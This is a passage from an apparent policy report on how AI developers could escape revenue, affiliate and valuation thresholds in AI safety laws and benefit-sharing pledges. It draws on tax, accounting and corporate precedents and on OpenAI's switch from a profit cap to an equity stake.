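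Governments have faced the same choice with mines. Western Australia charges a royalty of 7.5% on the value of most of its iron ore, whether or not the mine makes a profit. A mine that sells $100 million of ore and has $95 million of costs owes $7.5 million, which turns a $5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss. A tax on profit would leave the mine profitable, but it can bring in very little. When Australia introduced a national tax on unusually large mining profits in 2012, the government expected about A$3 billion in the first year but collected about A$200 million. Falling ore prices explain part of the shortfall. Companies could also deduct the market value of their existing mines and the royalties they had paid to the states.

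Companies can also reduce the royalties they owe by calculating them on net rather than gross revenue. The mining company BHP sold iron ore through a marketing business in Singapore and deducted marketing costs before it calculated what it owed Western Australia. In 2019, BHP and its partners agreed to pay the state A$250 million to settle the dispute. An AI developer that owed the public a share of its revenue would have the same reason to deduct a cloud company's fee before calculating that share.

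Digital services taxes tax technology companies on their revenue. The United Kingdom introduced one in April 2020, partly because multinationals could shift their profits elsewhere. It charged 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earned from British users. A group owed it only if these services brought in more than £500 million worldwide and more than £25 million from British users, and the first £25 million from British users was exempt. In 2022 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the tax had raised £358 million in its first year, 30% more than forecast. Eighteen groups had paid it, and five of them had paid 90% of the total.

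Customers bore some of the cost. Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2%, and Google added 2% to the price of advertisements shown in Britain. If an AI developer did the same, its customers would fund part of the benefit it had promised to share.

The British tax also has an exception for groups that make little or no profit. Instead of 2% of revenue, they can choose to pay a rate of 0.8 times their profit margin, so a group with a 1% margin pays 0.8% of revenue and one with a loss pays nothing. This removes the unfairness but brings costs back into the calculation, so any group with a margin below 2.5% gains by assigning more of its costs to its British digital services.

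Pakistan has limited this problem by making companies pay either a tax on profit or a small tax on turnover, whichever is larger. With rates of 35% and 0.5%, a company whose declared profit is below about 1.4% of its turnover pays the turnover tax, so inventing more costs saves it nothing. *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity* (Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2015) found that companies' declared profits clustered around that margin. It estimated that taxing turnover reduced evasion by as much as 60% to 70% of corporate income, and that switching entirely from taxing profit to taxing turnover could raise 74% more tax without lowering companies' total profits after tax. The gain would be smaller among audited AI developers, which have less room to invent costs. A pledge with a similar minimum would still guarantee the beneficiaries something from a developer that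 reinvested all its profit, although a developer with real losses would have to pay too.

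## Which companies count as one developer

If the example company moved $200 million of its sales into a second company, its own revenue would fall from $520 million to $320 million. California could then treat it as a large developer only by adding the two companies' revenue together. Every measure of a company's size, including profit and development spending, needs a rule for which companies to count together.

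### Tests of control

Most of these rules depend on control. A company controls another if it holds more than half of the votes, but it can also have control with fewer votes or none. US securities regulations define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether that power comes from votes, a contract or something else. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, for example, appoints the company's directors even though others own most of the shares.

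The US Small Business Administration (SBA) uses a wider definition. It decides which companies qualify for loans and contracts reserved for small businesses, so it has long experience with companies that want to look small. Under its rule, eCFR's *How does SBA determine affiliation?*, the power to control a company counts even if nobody uses it. An owner with less than half the votes can have this power if its block is large compared with the others, or if it can veto ordinary board decisions. The SBA also links companies run by the same people, and it may link companies with common investments. It can presume that a company is economically dependent on another that provided at least 70% of its receipts over three years.

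UK merger law goes further still, because the lowest level of control it recognizes is "material influence" over a company's policy, as Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point* explains.

Suppose a cloud company holds 30% of the votes in the example company, no other owner has more than 5%, and the cloud company accounts for $120 million of the $520 million in sales.

| Test | Is the cloud company an affiliate? |
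|---|---|
| More than half of the votes | No |
| Power to direct management | Only if it can choose most of the directors in practice, or has such power by contract |
| Large block compared with other owners (SBA) | Yes |
| 70% of receipts (SBA) | No, its share is 23% |
| Material influence (UK merger law) | Probably |

If the cloud company is an affiliate of the example company, its revenue counts too. The total would then be many billions of dollars, and delaying invoices or reporting net revenue will not bring it below $500 million.

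### What the AI laws add together

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. Its definitions do not explain what control means. The wording closely follows securities regulations and California's corporations code, so a court would probably borrow their test, which is whether one party has the power to direct the other's management and policies.

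Counting companies under common control as one developer can bring in revenue from an unrelated industry. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and the AI developer xAI before they merged in February 2026, so in January SpaceX's revenue from rocket launches would have counted toward xAI's total.

California's law adds together affiliates' revenue but not their compute. It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose the example company had performed half of its 1.3×10^26 operations and a sister company had performed the other half on the same model. The model would be a frontier model, but each company would have used only 6.5×10^25 operations, so under a literal reading neither would be a frontier developer. A court might reject that result, for instance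 by holding that a parent that ordered the whole run had used all the compute.

New York's act leaves less room for this argument. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of an affiliate and a frontier developer, but it also defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert". Under that definition, the two sister companies could count as one developer. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions "materially identical". The numbers are the same, but the definition of a person could decide a case in which several companies share the work.

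### Four ways to divide a developer

Putting training in one subsidiary and sales in another does not lower the revenue total in any of the three states, because the same parent controls both companies. The sales subsidiary's $520 million would still count toward the revenue of a training subsidiary with no customers.

It is less clear who would have to publish the report that accompanies a new model. In California this duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys a model, meaning one that makes it available to a third party. The sales subsidiary did not train the model, and the training subsidiary could argue that it only passed the model to a sister company. The state could answer that a separate company is a third party, so the transfer was a deployment. The EU Act avoids most of this argument. As Yew and colleagues explain, its main duties fall on the "provider", which includes a company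 that has a model developed for it and sells it under its own name.

**A joint venture with no majority owner.** Suppose the example company and three partners each own a quarter of a venture that takes on $200 million of the company's sales and trains the next model. If no owner can direct the venture, California would probably not add its revenue to the company's. The venture would then have $200 million of revenue and the company $320 million, so both would avoid the heavier duties. New York and Illinois could combine the revenues only by showing that the owners and the venture were acting in concert, and no court has decided what that means in these laws.

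When several owners have roughly equal minority stakes, the SBA instead presumes that each of them controls the company unless they show otherwise. California's privacy law also has a provision for joint ventures whose owners each hold at least 40%, but SB 53 has nothing similar. However, the example company would give up far more in this kind of venture than through an accounting change. It would lose three-quarters of the venture's profit and could no longer decide alone what the venture trains or sells.

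**A research institute that a company funds but does not own.** A company might give a nonprofit institute $300 million a year to train models, in return for early access to them. If the company appoints most of the trustees, the two are probably affiliates. If it only provides the money, California would have little basis for adding the company's revenue to the institute's, even if the institute would close without next year's grant. The SBA's 70% presumption targets this sort of dependence.

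The institute might still cross the revenue threshold on its own. US nonprofits record most gifts as revenue, so an institute that received $600 million in donations could be a large developer, while a startup that raised $600 million from investors would not be. Some research is exempt in any case. New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The EU exempts models built solely for scientific research and development, and Yew and colleagues point out that the wording does not clearly exclude commercial companies' research from this exemption.

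Many developers train their models on rented hardware. The developer is the company that trains the model, and renting machines to it does not make a cloud company its affiliate. The cloud company's revenue would count toward the developer's only if it controlled the developer in some other way, such as through votes or a right to choose directors.

A supplier could in principle control a customer that depends on it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered this when Microsoft invested in the French developer Mistral, which also used Microsoft's cloud. According to Linklaters' *The rise of 'intelligent' partnerships* (2024), the CMA found that the agreements were not significant enough to make Mistral dependent on Microsoft. The SBA's 70% test would not catch a dependent customer either, because it measures where a company's income comes from, not where it buys its supplies.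 The test could catch the supplier instead. The cloud company CoreWeave received 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, not far below the 70% threshold.

### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A company can also obtain most of what makes a developer valuable without buying the developer. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders and almost all the rest of the team of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) reports that Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology and, separately, for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line and lent back some of the engineers for a transition period. Press reports put the payments at about $650 million.

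The CMA treated the deal as a merger and then cleared it. It reasoned that a team's knowledge is central to building AI models, so hiring a team could amount to acquiring a business "even without further assets". But it regarded what was left of Inflection as an independent company.

Google made a similar deal in July 2025 with Windsurf, which sells a programming tool. Google paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive license and hired the chief executive and some of the researchers, but took no stake. Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf days later. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder and other senior staff, reportedly for about $20 billion. Groq continued as a separate company.

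None of the three state laws would add the companies together because of such a deal, since a license and employment contracts do not give the buyer power over the company left behind. This matters little for the buyers' revenue, as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia are all far above $500 million, but it could affect who counts as the developer of a model. If a large company licensed the example company's model and hired its staff, it would not have trained the model, and it could fine-tune it extensively without using 10^26 operations of its own. The example company would still be the frontier developer under California's law, but it would have hardly any staff left to assess the model's risks.

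These deals are not evidence that anyone was trying to escape AI safety duties. Microsoft's deal came 18 months before California enacted SB 53, and Groq designs chips. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which it redacted from the published decision. Companies may also choose this structure because it is quicker than a takeover, leaves unwanted liabilities behind or may attract less attention from competition authorities.

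The same structure could be more useful in reverse, with a large company helping its own researchers start a separate laboratory, supplying the money and computing, and licensing back the resulting model. Another SBA rule lets the agency treat two companies as affiliates when key people from one set up and run the other in the same field, and the old company supports the new one with contracts, money or facilities. The AI laws contain no such rule, so a regulator would have to prove control in the ordinary way.

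### Enron and the rule that followed

Accountants have faced the same problem in deciding which companies belong in a group's consolidated accounts. In the 1990s, a US company could set up a separate entity and leave it out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and supplied at least 3% of its capital. The company could arrange loans for the other 97%.

The energy company Enron used many such entities to hide debt and losses. In 1997 it wanted to buy out its partner in an investment venture called JEDI without bringing the venture into its own accounts, so it arranged for a new entity, Chewco, to buy the partner's share for $383 million. An Enron employee ran Chewco, and almost all of its money came from loans. A 3% outside stake would have been about $11.5 million, but a bank that lent most of this sum required $6.6 million in cash as security, so too little of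 the money was at risk.

Chewco therefore failed even this lenient test, and Enron should have included both entities in its accounts from the start. Including them when it corrected its accounts in November 2001 reduced its reported profit for 1997 to 2000 by about $405 million and added as much as $711 million to its debt. Enron filed for bankruptcy the next month. Enron had broken the rule, but another company could have obeyed it and still kept the same $383 million out of its accounts by raising another $6.6 million of genuine outside money.

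In 2003, the US accounting standard-setter introduced a rule for "variable interest entities". These are, roughly, entities whose owners have invested too little to support them, or lack the usual powers and risks of owners. The company that would bear most of such an entity's expected losses, or receive most of its expected gains, had to include the entity in its own accounts, regardless of who held the votes.

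Banks soon found a way around this test. Many sponsored entities called conduits, which bought loans and other assets with short-term borrowing. A bank could sell an outside investor a note that absorbed just over half of the conduit's expected losses. Those expected losses were small because the assets were considered safe, and the bank could still guarantee the conduit against much larger losses. In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Bens and Monahan found that US banks responded to the rule partly by sponsoring less of this borrowing and partly by paying for restructurings that kept conduits out of their accounts.

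The standard-setter replaced the calculation in 2009. A company now has to consolidate such an entity if it directs the activities that matter most to the entity's performance and has a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. The largest US banks added hundreds of billions of dollars of assets to their accounts when the change took effect. This test is harder to defeat by selling a small note, but companies and auditors have to judge which activities matter most. In 2025, Meta placed a $27 billion data center in a joint venture 80% owned by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta leases the site and manages its construction, but does not consolidate the venture.

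The banks' response is better evidence of how AI developers would respond to regulation than Enron's fraud, because the banks acted openly and with their auditors' approval. It suggests that developers would also restructure around a fixed ownership percentage if the duties were expensive enough. It does not show how many would, because the banks could redesign a conduit without changing their main business, whereas a developer that split off its research team might lose control of its most valuable asset.

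### Wide or narrow definitions

Supporters of a wide definition can point out that a company may be able to influence a laboratory without votes or board seats if it supplies the laboratory's money, computing and customers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that one developer can include "multiple legal entities in formal partnership", because partners could otherwise divide a model's development so that each stayed below the threshold. This definition would cover the two sister companies that each performed half of a training run. It would not cover companies that cooperated without a formal agreement, and the paper leaves the detailed rules on joint projects to future standards.

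A narrow definition also makes splitting harder to detect. New York requires a privately held large developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. The list would help the state find hidden links between companies, but a developer that has already split itself into small parts does not have to file it.

Wide definitions can impose duties on companies that have no say in how a model is built. A pension fund with shares in two laboratories does not run either of them. If shared investors were enough to make the laboratories affiliates, a startup with $30 million of revenue could count as a large developer because of a rival's sales, which it might have no right to see. The SBA has had to write exceptions for this reason. A minority investor can block a sale of the company or a new share issue without being treated as controlling it, and some investment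 funds are exempt. During the pandemic, startups still feared losing access to emergency loans because the agency might count the employees of every company their investors controlled.

Cloud companies would have a similar complaint. If supplying most of a laboratory's computing made them affiliates, they might stop offering small developers credit or long contracts. Companies would also have to pay to find out whether the law covered them. After the Inflection decision, the lawyer Ronan Scanlan warned in Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision* (2024) that a "vast number of companies" might have to assess whether hiring staff counted as a merger. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's yearly review of its definitions must consider how complex it is to determine who is covered.

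Even an experienced regulator can find it hard to decide whether two companies count as one. In the Inflection case, the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products because Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy. Six months later, the CMA decided in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The two decisions are consistent, because a merger requires a change in control and the CMA concluded that Microsoft's influence dated from 2019. But a law that treated two companies as one developer whenever one could materially influence the other would have added all of Microsoft's revenue to OpenAI's.

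The objections to a wide definition are much stronger for revenue than for compute. Adding an investor's revenue can turn a small laboratory into a large developer even though its model and resources haven't changed, whereas adding the compute that several partners used to train one model counts only what went into that model. A legislature could therefore combine the compute that all partners used to train a model, but add revenue only from companies with real power over the developer. The four-owner joint venture would still escape the revenue test, but its owners would have to give up sole control of the model.

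## Capped profits, equity stakes and market value

The methods described so far change the number that a company's obligation depends on, or the list of companies that owe it. A company can also renegotiate the obligation itself. OpenAI did this in 2025. It had promised a nonprofit all returns above a limit, and it replaced that promise with an ordinary block of shares.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

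OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) limited how much each investor could ever receive and promised the rest to the nonprofit. The limit for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor and expected them to be lower.

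OpenAI's profit cap was based on the money investors received, which the company could not have changed by depreciating its chips faster or adjusting a royalty between subsidiaries. It could have delayed the nonprofit's share by reinvesting its profit, but investors would then have had to wait for their money too.

The contract was the weak point. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, the press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a limit of 100 times an investment would become about 620 times after ten years, and the nonprofit would have to wait until investors had received the larger sum.

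### The Microsoft contract

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, contained a different kind of trigger. Microsoft's commercial license, agreed in 2019, covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had reached AGI.

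*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information on the test for AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft chose in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The contract is not public, and the figure comes from documents OpenAI gave to investors.

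Under this deal, OpenAI had a reason to cross the threshold, because doing so would free it from Microsoft, and Microsoft had a reason to deny that OpenAI had crossed it. The two companies could have argued over the word "ability". Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* reports that OpenAI expected only $4 billion of revenue in 2024, but OpenAI could have claimed that a new model was capable of eventually earning $100 billion.

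The companies never had that argument because they kept changing the contract. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models the panel had judged to be AGI (Fortune, 2025). The April 2026 revision was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Under it, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause is dead.

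Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Reuters cited a report by The Information that total payments are capped at $38 billion, but could not verify it. If the report is right, OpenAI will owe nothing more after $190 billion of revenue. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030, which implies a forecast of about $675 billion of revenue.

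Microsoft could ask for something in return each time because it was a party to the contract and had its own lawyers. The public, which the profit cap was meant to benefit, had to rely on the nonprofit's directors and on state officials.

### From a cap to a stake

OpenAI's main argument for dropping the cap was that it needed far more money than it had foreseen. In 2019 it expected to raise around $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Sam Altman gave another reason in a letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

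Investors were also pressing for the change. Those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI did not remove its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, although Bloomberg had reported that the October 2024 round attracted more money than OpenAI wanted.

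OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the caps. It still appoints the company's directors, and it received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. The example here assumes that the investors' limits added up to $1 trillion, an invented figure because OpenAI never published the total. It leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier stake and any later change in the 26%.

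| Total eventually paid to owners | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The equity stake is worth more than the profit cap if OpenAI becomes a very successful company of a familiar kind, but the cap is worth more if OpenAI becomes richer than any company has ever been, which is the case it was designed for. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of the board in *Built to benefit everyone*, made the related point that the foundation now has a route to large resources before AGI arrives. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, quotes Altman saying in 2020 that OpenAI might capture "all future value in the universe", which he called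 "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

Altman's later point about competition both supports and weakens OpenAI's case. If rivals make enormous profits unlikely, the cap was worth little to the nonprofit, but keeping it would also have cost investors little. OpenAI could answer that investors objected to the complexity more than the cost, since ordinary shares are easier to value and sell.

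In a May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that dropping the caps could move extraordinary wealth from the public to investors. After the final deal, its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) said the organizers would be pleased if the foundation's new stake matched the expected value of its old rights, but that OpenAI had not disclosed enough for anyone to check. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, including a power for the foundation to halt a model's release on safety grounds, but none restored the foundation's claim to profits above the caps.

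The foundation's compensation includes a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant narrows the gap in the table's lower rows. The Information reported that it could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion.

The warrant also has a trigger, a target share price, and the other shareholders would gain if the price stayed below it. Paying a large dividend or spinning off a valuable division shortly before the deadline would lower the share price by moving assets out of the company. Warrants usually adjust for such events, but OpenAI had not disclosed this one's full terms when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal. The campaign also worried that the foundation, which has the opposite incentive, might favor speed over caution to reach the target.

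### Who could sue over a Windfall Clause?

OpenAI's nonprofit was a single organization with a contractual right to the money. But the Windfall Clause, under which a company would promise to give away part of any extreme profit, leaves open who would hold that right. If the beneficiary were "humanity", no specific person or organization could sue to enforce the promise.

Even a named beneficiary might recover little if the company broke its promise early. Under English law, whose rules on remedies resemble those of other common-law countries, a court normally awards the money that would put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. But the court counts only losses that both sides could see were reasonably likely when they signed. If the loss depends on uncertain events, the judge estimates the chance and awards nothing for a merely speculative possibility.

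Suppose a signatory sells its unfinished model to a non-signatory, in breach of a term forbidding such sales. The sale price would count as profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out, but a price agreed before anyone expects a windfall might fall below the clause's first bracket. If the beneficiary would have received $10 billion from a windfall and engineers put the chance of one at 50%, the promise would be worth $5 billion. A skeptical judge who put the chance at 5% would award only $500 million, so the company would be better off breaking its promise and paying damages.

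A judge could instead order the company to keep its promise. English courts rarely do this when money would be adequate compensation. They also refuse if the person seeking the order gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer.

The problem is smaller once a windfall has arrived, because the beneficiary could then calculate the sum from the accounts and sue for it as an unpaid debt. Critics have argued that so rich a company could still outspend anyone who sued it. O'Keefe was not persuaded, partly because governments and other companies might have grown much richer too, and suggested several ways to help the claimant:

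- Name one recipient, or a few, so that whoever bears the cost of suing also gets the money.
- Make the company pay the legal costs of those who enforce the clause.
- Borrow terms from loan contracts, such as rules on accounting and on where the company may be based.
- Turn the obligation into a security, a standardized claim that its holder can sell. O'Keefe considers this the best option.

These changes would make a claim easier to bring, but they would not stop the recipient from giving it up. OpenAI's nonprofit was the kind of recipient O'Keefe recommends, and its board unanimously approved the exchange. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also joined the new company's board. A security with many independent holders would be harder to renegotiate. For most publicly sold corporate bonds, US law generally prevents a company from reducing what it owes a bondholder without that bondholder's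 consent, except in bankruptcy.

A clause could also promise shares instead of money. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that nobody can buy elsewhere.

### What a shareholder gains from reinvestment

Giving beneficiaries shares also removes much of a company's incentive to keep reported profit low. In the earlier example, a company escaped a profit trigger by spending an extra $30 billion on research. A beneficiary with 5% of the shares would own 5% of whatever that research produced. If the research was worth what it cost, the beneficiary's part would be worth $1.5 billion, even though reported profit fell. Faster depreciation would not hurt the beneficiary either, and a company that hands over the stake in advance has no threshold to stay below.

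The public still has to wait for money from the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI's equity and $26.8 billion of rights to its shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its holdings. It has committed $25 billion to health and to protection against AI risks, but the announcement gave no timetable. To spend much more, it would have to receive dividends, borrow or sell shares, and selling a large block quickly would push down the price.

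### How a company can take value from a shareholder

A company can shrink a shareholder's percentage by issuing new shares, which investors call dilution. The harm depends on the price of the new shares. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and a foundation owns 26%, or $130 billion. If the company sells $50 billion of new shares at a fair price, the foundation's percentage falls to 23.6%, but the company is now worth $550 billion and the stake is still worth $130 billion. If it sells the same number of shares to a favored investor at half price, the stake's value falls to about $124 billion. Shareholders can protect themselves with a right to buy part of every new issue, but a charity or a government may not have the cash to use it.

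New shares can also carry better rights than old ones. An investor might pay $50 billion for preferred shares that entitle it to the first $100 billion from any sale of the company. The foundation would keep its percentage of the ordinary shares but receive less if the company sold for a low price. OpenAI says all its shareholders now own the same type of stock. To keep it that way, a shareholder would need a veto over new classes of stock.

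The people who control a company can also move its value to another company in which they own a larger share. Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer called this tunneling in a 2000 article in the *American Economic Review*. Suppose a developer's founders own 20% of it and 100% of a separate robotics company. If the developer licenses its best model to the robotics company for $1 billion less than the license is worth, the founders lose $200 million through the developer and gain $1 billion through the robotics company. A public fund with 5% of the developer loses $50 million. This works like the underpriced royalty, but it takes money from shareholders.

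Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan (2002) looked for tunneling among Indian business groups. They predicted how much each company's profit should rise when its industry did well, then checked which companies' profits actually rose. Expected profit tended to be missing from companies in which the controlling family owned little and to appear in those where it owned more. Siegel and Choudhury (2012) objected that differences in business strategy could explain much of this pattern. The evidence from China is more direct. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010) found that controlling shareholders had taken tens of billions of yuan from listed companies as loans, which the companies recorded under "other receivables".

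American shareholders have better protection than the beneficiaries of a pledge, because they can sue over an unfair deal with a controlling owner. In 2025, Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, made deals with controlling owners easier to defend. A public body that owns shares could add protection by contract. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it also received a warrant to buy another 5%, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business.

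### Market value as a trigger

A legislature could also use market value to decide which companies owe safety duties or a share of the gains. This would cover developers that have a lot of money but few customers. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, though its revenue that year was below California's threshold.

A listed company's market value is its share price times its number of shares. Thousands of traders set the price, and managers usually want it high. Managers can still lower it briefly, as the companies that kept their public float under $75 million apparently did, so a rule should use an average over many months instead of the value on one day. Buying back shares with borrowed money lowers market value for longer. If a company worth $500 billion spends $100 billion of borrowed money this way, its stock will be worth about $400 billion, although it owns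 the same models and chips. Adding debt to the value of the stock would solve this.

Most AI developers have been private for most of their history, and a private company has no daily share price. The press usually values one by multiplying the price per share that the latest investors paid by the total number of shares. But those investors often get protections that other shareholders lack. In 2014 the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46, which implied a value of $6 billion, and promised the buyers a return of at least 20% if it listed on a stock exchange. It listed a year later at $9 a share and had to give them extra shares.

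In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Gornall and Strebulaev used legal filings to value each class of shares at 135 US companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations were on average 48% above their estimates of fair value, and 14 were more than double. The estimates depend on a model of how likely each company was to succeed or fail, but the reported valuations were clearly too high, because they valued unprotected shares at the higher price of protected ones.

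A company usually gives investors protections in exchange for a higher headline valuation. Near a trigger, it could instead sell shares without those protections at a lower price. It could also avoid setting a price by raising money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares later. Private US companies that grant stock options already have a second, lower valuation from appraisers they hire to value their ordinary shares for tax purposes. A low figure lets employees buy shares more cheaply. If a rule accepted either valuation, the developer could choose which one to use.

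### Taxes paid in shares and public stakes

In *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock* (2022), Saez and Zucman proposed that companies based in G20 countries pay 0.2% of the value of their stock every year. The tax would cover all listed companies and large private ones, and raise about $180 billion a year. Companies could pay by issuing new shares to the government.

Payment in shares avoids most of the valuation problem. A government that takes 0.2% of a private developer's shares gets 0.2% of the company, whether it is worth $5 billion or $50 billion. The government still needs valuations to decide which private companies are large enough to have to pay, and companies would still have an incentive to stay below that threshold or move their headquarters.

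Altman proposed a steeper version in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give shares worth 2.5% of their market value to a fund that distributed money to every American adult. After ten years the fund would own about 22% of a company that paid entirely in new shares, compared with about 2% under Saez and Zucman's rate.

AI companies have since returned to the idea, mostly without specifying a formula. In October 2025, Anthropic listed national wealth funds with stakes in AI among possible responses to rapid economic disruption. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reported that by July OpenAI was discussing giving the US government a 5% stake before listing its shares.

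At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 5% government stake would be worth $25 billion. If OpenAI created new shares for it, every existing owner's percentage would shrink in proportion. The foundation's 26% holding would fall to 24.7%, so about $6.5 billion of the government's $25 billion would come from a charity that is already supposed to serve the public.

Such a stake would also give the government a financial interest in a company it regulates. If a safety rule lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose $2.5 billion on its shares. That loss would be small compared with the federal budget, but officials might still hesitate to announce a rule that visibly cut the value of a fund that pays voters. The government would have less reason to protect any one developer if the fund held shares in the whole stock market, although the fund would also receive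 less if one developer captured most of the gains.

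## Research spending and development cost

A young AI developer may have little revenue, no profit and no share price, but it must spend money to build a frontier model. A law could therefore base its trigger on either yearly research spending or development cost. Yearly research spending covers all of a company's AI research in a year, across all its models, while development cost covers a single model, possibly over several years.

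Suppose the example company spent $1.05 billion on AI research last year, including $250 million on computing for its main model's final training run (these figures are invented). A measure of research spending would count the full $1.05 billion, while a measure of the model's development cost could count $250 million or much more, depending on how much of the company's spending on experiments, data and salaries the law assigns to that model.

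### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. Their illustrative trigger would cover any company that spent $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a fast-growing developer would not escape the law for a year, as it can under California's revenue test.

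Ball and Ramakrishnan favor regulating AI developers as institutions mainly because some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together, for example if one is a skilled agent and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs, by contrast, change slowly enough for regulators to approve them one at a time.

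A rule for developers also makes it less important to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when companies constantly adjust and combine existing models. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high threshold would exempt startups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the five to ten US companies at the frontier.

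Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a developer might split its research among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They answer that the law can already treat related companies as one, and that evasion by so few firms would be obvious. But banks restructured their conduits openly and lawfully, so seeing what a company is doing is not always enough to stop it. They also concede that dangerous capabilities could spread to cheaper models behind the frontier, and write that for those "we do not have any very good answer".

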